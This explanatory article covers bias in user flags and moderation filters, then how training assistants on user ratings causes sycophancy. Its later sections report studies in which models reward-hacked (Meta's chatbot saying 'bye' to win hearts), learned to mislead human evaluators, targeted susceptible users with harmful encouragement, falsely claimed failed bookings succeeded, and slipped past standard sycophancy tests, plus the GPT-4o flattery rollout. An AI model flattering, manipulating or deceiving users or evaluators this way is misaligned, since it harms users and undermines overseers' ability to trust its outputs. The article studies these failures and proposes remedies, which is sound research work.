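Enock and colleagues say people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side, but those figures compare odds. In the four experiments above, the share of abuse that people flagged was 12% to 22% higher when it targeted their own side. But they flagged harmless criticism four to nine times as often when it targeted their own side. A group whose posts mostly reach its opponents could therefore collect many false flags. In the experiment on political parties, however, only Republicans showed this bias toward their own side. The participants were looking for comments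 to flag, so they probably flagged more than they would in everyday use.

The identity of the person posting may matter less. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed 2,500 Americans four inflammatory posts that broke no rules, and varied the name and photo to suggest a Black or white man or woman. These changes made no significant difference to how often people reported the posts, although Democrats reported all four more often than Republicans did. Each post's wording stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether people flag posts in a particular dialect more often.

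A high removal rate for one group is not enough to show that a filter is biased. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) summarises a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black users, trans users and conservatives all reported many removals. The conservatives' posts had often broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, whereas Black and trans users described losing posts that followed the rules and were about their own experiences.

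Reviewers can be biased too. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed the opinions of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 social media comments. For the same comments, Asian respondents wanted removal 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and women 33%, compared with 30% for men. The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the team, but by 12% when men made up 90%.

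A moderation team that matched the American population still gave Black and LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users the least protection. LGB users were protected as well as others only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB. These respondents were giving personal opinions, though, and trained reviewers with detailed rules might disagree less. Rules don't remove the problem entirely, because someone still has to decide whether a particular joke is demeaning.

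### Dialect and group bias in filters

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that biased labels can produce biased filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a study from that year in which Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, so part of the bias came from missing context. Davidson and colleagues found similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

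*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) later tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. The model's toxicity scores averaged 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. Average scores don't show how many harmless messages a filter would block, which also depends on the threshold the developer sets.

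Commercial filters make mistakes in both directions. In *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sent about five million queries to five services in 2024. The table compares the results for Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit comments, and SBIC, which contains more stereotypes and implied hate:

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text marked as hateful | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text marked as hateful | SBIC: hateful text missed |
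|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

The services often reacted to the name of a group. In one test of 400 statements about Jewish people, half harmless, Google's service marked 385 as toxic. The services also tended to block people who were arguing against hate speech or using a reclaimed slur. Some of the services have changed since then, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes filters make than of how any of these services performs today.

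Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, including two current guard models (filters for AI systems), separated harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew as the systems improved.

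*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Meta's Llama Guard filter on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation. Llama Guard 3 marked fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, as unsafe, but often above 30% to 50% of those in other languages. If users flag few messages in Igbo, retraining on flags will do little to close that gap.

### How OpenAI chooses messages to label

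*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected training examples for its moderation system from ordinary traffic, without relying on user flags. The company drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored the text with its current filter. It then selected some texts at random for people to label, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were near 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

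About 40% of the texts selected using the filter's scores broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. A batch of 2,000 contained about 37 texts about self-harm instead of two. But a violation that the filter confidently scores as harmless can reach a labeller only through the random part of the selection, so a developer who drops that part to save money would stop finding the filter's worst misses.

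Human labels didn't remove the bias either. Early versions of the filter classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples that paired insults with groups of people or with harmless objects, such as a black blanket. These examples helped the filter detect hate more accurately, but the word "gay" could still raise a message's hate score. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English.

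OpenAI has since changed how it builds filters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says GPT-4 helped staff write clearer categories for classifiers, and warns that further testing is needed to ensure the classifiers don't worsen bias. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a larger change. The company's internal Safety Reasoner takes a written policy along with the content and works out whether the content breaks it, so staff can change the policy without retraining the model. gpt-oss-safeguard lets other developers do the same. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

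With such a system, a confirmed false flag may show that a sentence in the policy needs rewriting, and a rewritten sentence is easier to inspect than a change in a classifier's weights. But Safety Reasoner has not fully replaced the older method. It learned from expert judgments, and for subjects such as self-harm, small classifiers still select the content it examines. If they miss a message in Igbo, Safety Reasoner does not examine it. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

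### Remedies and their assumptions

The most reliable fix is to label random samples of messages that nobody flagged. In the two-group example, 1.6% of the unflagged messages in each group are violations, so a sample of 2,000 from either group would contain about 32 violations. Adding the estimated 1,600 unflagged violations to the 400 confirmed ones shows that the groups break the rules equally often.

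The developer should sample blocked messages separately. After the first round of the feedback loop, about 143 of 200 randomly chosen blocked messages from group B would be harmless, enough to reveal the mistake in a day. This assumes that reviewers understand both groups' speech and that privacy rules let them read the messages.

Another approach, learning from positive and unlabelled examples, treats confirmed violations as positive and every other message as unknown instead of harmless. If every violation has the same 20% chance of being flagged, inverse-probability weighting counts each confirmed flag as five violations. With 400 confirmed flags per 100,000 messages, this gives the correct violation rate of 2% for both groups. Unreviewed flags would give about 3% for group A and 6% for group B, so the method depends on reviewers removing the false flags first.

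The chance of a flag is rarely the same for every violation. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a more general case in which the chance depends on the example's features. If developers know that chance, they can give more weight in training to the kinds of violations that users seldom flag. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that accounting for bias in which positive examples get labeled improved classifiers even when they didn't know exactly how the labeling worked, though they still had to make some assumptions about it.

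A wrong guess can cause a large error. If users flag only 5% of group B's violations but the developer assumes 20%, the estimate for group B is 0.5% instead of 2%. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of violation that users never flag, because there are no examples to weight. The developer needs a random sample to find such violations and to estimate the chance of a flag for the others.

Developers can also use the same random samples to measure error rates by group. They need to count both the harmless messages the filter blocks and the violations it misses. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system understands worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers report only wrongly blocked messages. For example, a filter that never blocks anything in Igbo would have no wrongly blocked Igbo messages, however many violations it missed.

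These comparisons require many labels. A random sample of 2,000 messages from group A would contain only about 40 violations, so if the filter missed half of them, the margin of error on its estimated miss rate would be about 15 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of eleven languages will look larger than it is, because chance alone would produce some gap even if the filter worked equally well in all of them. The developer also needs to know which group each message belongs to. The language is usually obvious, but guessing someone's race from their dialect is unreliable and intrusive.

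Appeals let people challenge a block, and each successful appeal gives the developer a harmless message with the correct label. If 2% of group B's blocked messages led to an appeal, reviewers would receive about 100 appeals over harmless messages and 40 over real violations. They would overturn 71% of the blocks they reviewed, a clear sign that something was wrong.

Appeals help only if people know that the filter blocked their message and think an appeal is worth the effort. Someone who has lost several posts may not bother. Appeals also reveal nothing about violations that the filter let through. Chien and colleagues studied a related remedy, in which applicants learn what they could change to get a different decision. They warn that people may change only what the model measures, without changing what it is supposed to predict. If a filter told users which word had caused a block, a harasser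 could misspell it.

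## Retraining an assistant on user ratings

Developers can also train the assistant itself on ratings, which makes it produce more of whatever users rated highly. Users often rate better answers highly, but they sometimes do the same for agreement or praise. Training then increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of telling the truth or giving good advice.

### From a thumb to a reward signal

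Training requires far more scores than users will ever supply, so developers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate any answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot using heart reactions, which are much like an enthusiastic thumbs-up. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so the researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. The reward model learned from these to estimate an answer's chance of getting a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

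During training, the assistant wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training software made the assistant more likely to write answers like the one that scored highest. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, so the tastes of the few people who leave hearts shape answers for everyone. In the reward model's own training, an answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user was delighted but didn't react.

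User ratings are seldom the only reward. OpenAI also scores whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and says the weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. With just two signals, the calculation could be:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score

Here w is the weight on user ratings. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer that points out the flaw gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.3 from users. A flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9.

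| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| One third | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer wins once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight. That threshold depends on the gaps between the scores:

threshold = main gap ÷ (main gap + user gap)

In this case it is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6). If the main scores had been nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.60, the flattering answer would have won with a weight of just over 3%, so no single weight is safe for every question.

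Ratings also have an effect below the threshold. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for training on people's judgements. In their model, training changes how often each answer appears as follows:

share after training ∝ share before × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the model flatters the business plan's author 20% of the time before training, and β is 10. With no weight on ratings, training cuts flattery to about 1%. With a weight of 20%, training cuts it only to 7%, although the honest answer still has the higher reward. With a weight of 50%, flattery rises to 53%, or to 96% if β is 30.

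Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

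They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The same kind of training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people may favour answers that share their misconceptions. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a particularly risky source of rewards, because the rater nearly always wrote the prompt.

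### The case for using ratings

The main argument for training on ratings is that users know what they wanted. Paid annotators follow guidelines someone else wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. An annotator can check whether a recipe makes sense but not whether it suited the person who cooked it. Ratings are also free and arrive continuously from the people the product is for. The experience with BlenderBot 3x and with users' complaints about errors suggests that ratings contain information other methods miss.

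Meta's results give this argument some support. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of messages that later got hearts. New users whose share of thumbs-up was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 5% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, while those whose share of thumbs-down was 10 points higher had 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and someone who likes chatbots may both rate generously and come back.

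The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

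The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The same version said "bye" in about 2,000 more answers per 100,000. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant chat. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them.

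This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a feature that correlates with good answers instead of by giving better answers. Goodbyes are easy to spot. The reward model's more worrying faults were that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that taught it to score refusals low, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety score.

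### Experiments from 2024

Researchers had found such side effects before, including with implicit feedback. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to the public. The classifiers predicted how a user would react to a message. For each reply, the bot then wrote 20 candidates and sent the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Paid annotators compared these replies with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for undesirable behaviour.

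| Desired reaction | Lead over the original bot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons the new bot won minus the share it lost. Aiming for any reply made the bot more controversial and unfriendly without making it better. Pang and colleagues suggest it may have been provoking people into answering. Aiming for long replies gave the biggest lead but also produced more unfriendly messages, perhaps because an annoyed user can write a lot. Aiming for joy halved the controversial messages, though the researchers warn that avoiding controversy may also mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice. Users rated the joyful version insincere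 slightly more often than the original, at 22.5% against 20%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Later that year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For one of the question-answering models, the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Of the study's three rewards, this one is the closest to user ratings.

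People with relevant experience then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more if they were right. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
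| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave correct answers barely more often than before, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more. In the reading task, the models got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests evaluators thought to write. Ordinary users may spend much less than three minutes deciding whether to press a thumbs-up, so they could be easier to mislead. However, a programmer who runs the code for a week has a better chance of finding the fault.

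Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went further and trained models on thumbs from simulated users. Other language models played the users, because trying this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The researchers set up four situations:

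| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to return to a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| A flight or other booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

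At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers repeated the first experiment so that only 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main version, the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed those hints.

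Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the retrained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like chats, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The added examples did improve the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

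These experiments relied on assumptions about which answers users would reward. The models were also small even for 2024, although Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments couldn't show how real users would rate such answers or what would happen in a commercial assistant, but OpenAI had a real case within six months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

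OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For the April 2025 update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Their ratings were weaker evidence than they looked, because engineers had just trained the model to get thumbs-up, and it could have received more of them even if its answers had not improved.

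Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, though the official hands-on testing had not flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but its launch checks included no test for it. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of its good metrics despite the testers' concerns.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

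User feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI lists it among the signals its staff watched that weekend, and users were publicly complaining about the flattery. Complaints can reveal sycophancy when someone reads them, even if the same users' ratings helped cause it.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer, more cautious account on 2 May said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account states how much weight the thumbs ratings had or compares versions trained with and without them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from user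 ratings.

### What users rewarded in Claude

Anthropic's data show more directly which conversations thumbs ratings would favour. For *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), researchers used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude had written.

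| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk to the user's value judgements | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk to the user's actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted on distorted values | Well below average |
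| Signs that the user had acted on advice against their own values | Well below average |

The last three rows suggest that the ratings captured harm mainly when users recognised it. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, some people became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and thanked Claude for opening their eyes, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of these conversations.

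The higher ratings don't prove that users liked the harmful part. Each rating covered a whole conversation, which may also have contained useful help, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But the same pattern appeared in every subject area, so the ratings weren't higher simply because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code. If users had noticed the risk and disliked it, these conversations should have had lower ratings than average.

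The share of rated conversations with these risks rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't explain the rise. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the risk also increased within those subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released around the same time, but the increase took several months, so a sudden change in the model doesn't explain it well. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The share could also have risen because better models drew fewer complaints about simple failures.

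The researchers also tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, would encourage such behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a harmful reply, for example by asking Claude to make a personal decision, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and checked whether it picked harmful replies more often when it had more replies to choose from.

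The preference model showed no strong preference for or against the harmful replies. It didn't favour them as much as the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably reject them. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The result is still mildly reassuring about broader training, but it doesn't show what a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would do.

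### Meta's later approach

Meta has also reported a more limited use of ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the last deployed in April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also built models to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes.

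They used only two of these predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and only to help choose which answers went into the training data. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and describe their use in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Choosing examples this way probably limits the influence of ratings but doesn't remove it. If flattering answers have higher predicted ratings, more of them will enter the next model's training data.

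A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's answers above the old model's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. A reward model trained on conversations with Meta's own testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, average usage among active users fell by 2.9%, and the model had started to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, so they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

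That rule is sensible, but the team chose it to protect engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The main measures the team reports for checking answers include needless refusals, preachy tone and positive sentiment, but not agreement with a user's false beliefs. A character that flattered people and kept them talking could therefore pass these checks.

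### Remedies for sycophancy

Capping the weight on ratings is the simplest remedy. In the business-plan example, a cap of 20% keeps the honest answer ahead. But the same cap would fail wherever the main score barely separates the two answers. Even Meta's lower weight on hearts nearly tripled the share of answers containing "bye". The right cap also depends on the scale of the scores. If an engineer rescales the user scores so that the gaps double, the weight at which the flattering answer wins falls from a third to 20%. A developer should therefore test several weights, including zero, and look closely at the questions where users and the main score disagree.

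A more targeted option is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the business-plan example with a weight of 50%, the penalty is 0.15, which makes the two rewards equal and returns flattery to its original 20%. The developer needs a detector that recognises both the belief and the agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

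Longer-term satisfaction is harder to measure but closer to what users need. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Suppose the company asks users to rate the answers again a month later, after the flawed business plan has failed. Users might now give the flattering answer 0.4 and the honest one 0.7. The user rating would then favour the honest answer, as the other score does, so no weight on user ratings could reverse the result.

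Asking users for a later rating works only if they find out what happened. Most of the people in Anthropic's study who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and some might still give a thumbs-up a month later. Counting how many users return would be easier, but users who have become dependent on the assistant return too. Han and colleagues also found that long-term signals such as retention were much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions were.

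Developers can also combine ratings with separate truth checks. Wen and colleagues' results from using correct answers as the reward support this approach. For example, ratings could count only for answers that pass the check, so that users could influence tone and format without rewarding false answers for being pleasant. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule, which rewards an answer for predicted hearts only if it also has a high helpfulness score.

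Many flattering answers contain nothing that a fact checker could mark as false. For example, "This is a bold idea" may be true of a terrible plan. Williams and colleagues found that filters can push a model towards subtler manipulation. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Developers should therefore have people, preferably ones who didn't write the prompts, review a sample of highly rated conversations for habits that the automatic checks don't cover.

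Finally, developers can refuse to launch a model that fails a test for sycophancy. After its rollback, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback.

A basic test is to ask the model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong answer included. If the model answers correctly the first time and agrees with the wrong answer the second time, the user's opinion probably changed the model's answer. The test should also include conversations about personal decisions, where there may be no correct answer but the assistant can still encourage a user to do something reckless.

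An average score can hide failures concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the model gives harmful encouragement to 90% of them and nobody else. In a test of 1,000 typical conversations, it would fail about 18 times, a rate of 1.8% that might pass. A separate test of 200 conversations with susceptible users would produce about 180 failures. Developers should choose which groups to test separately and set the pass mark before they see the A/B results, because good ratings will otherwise make it tempting to explain a failure away.
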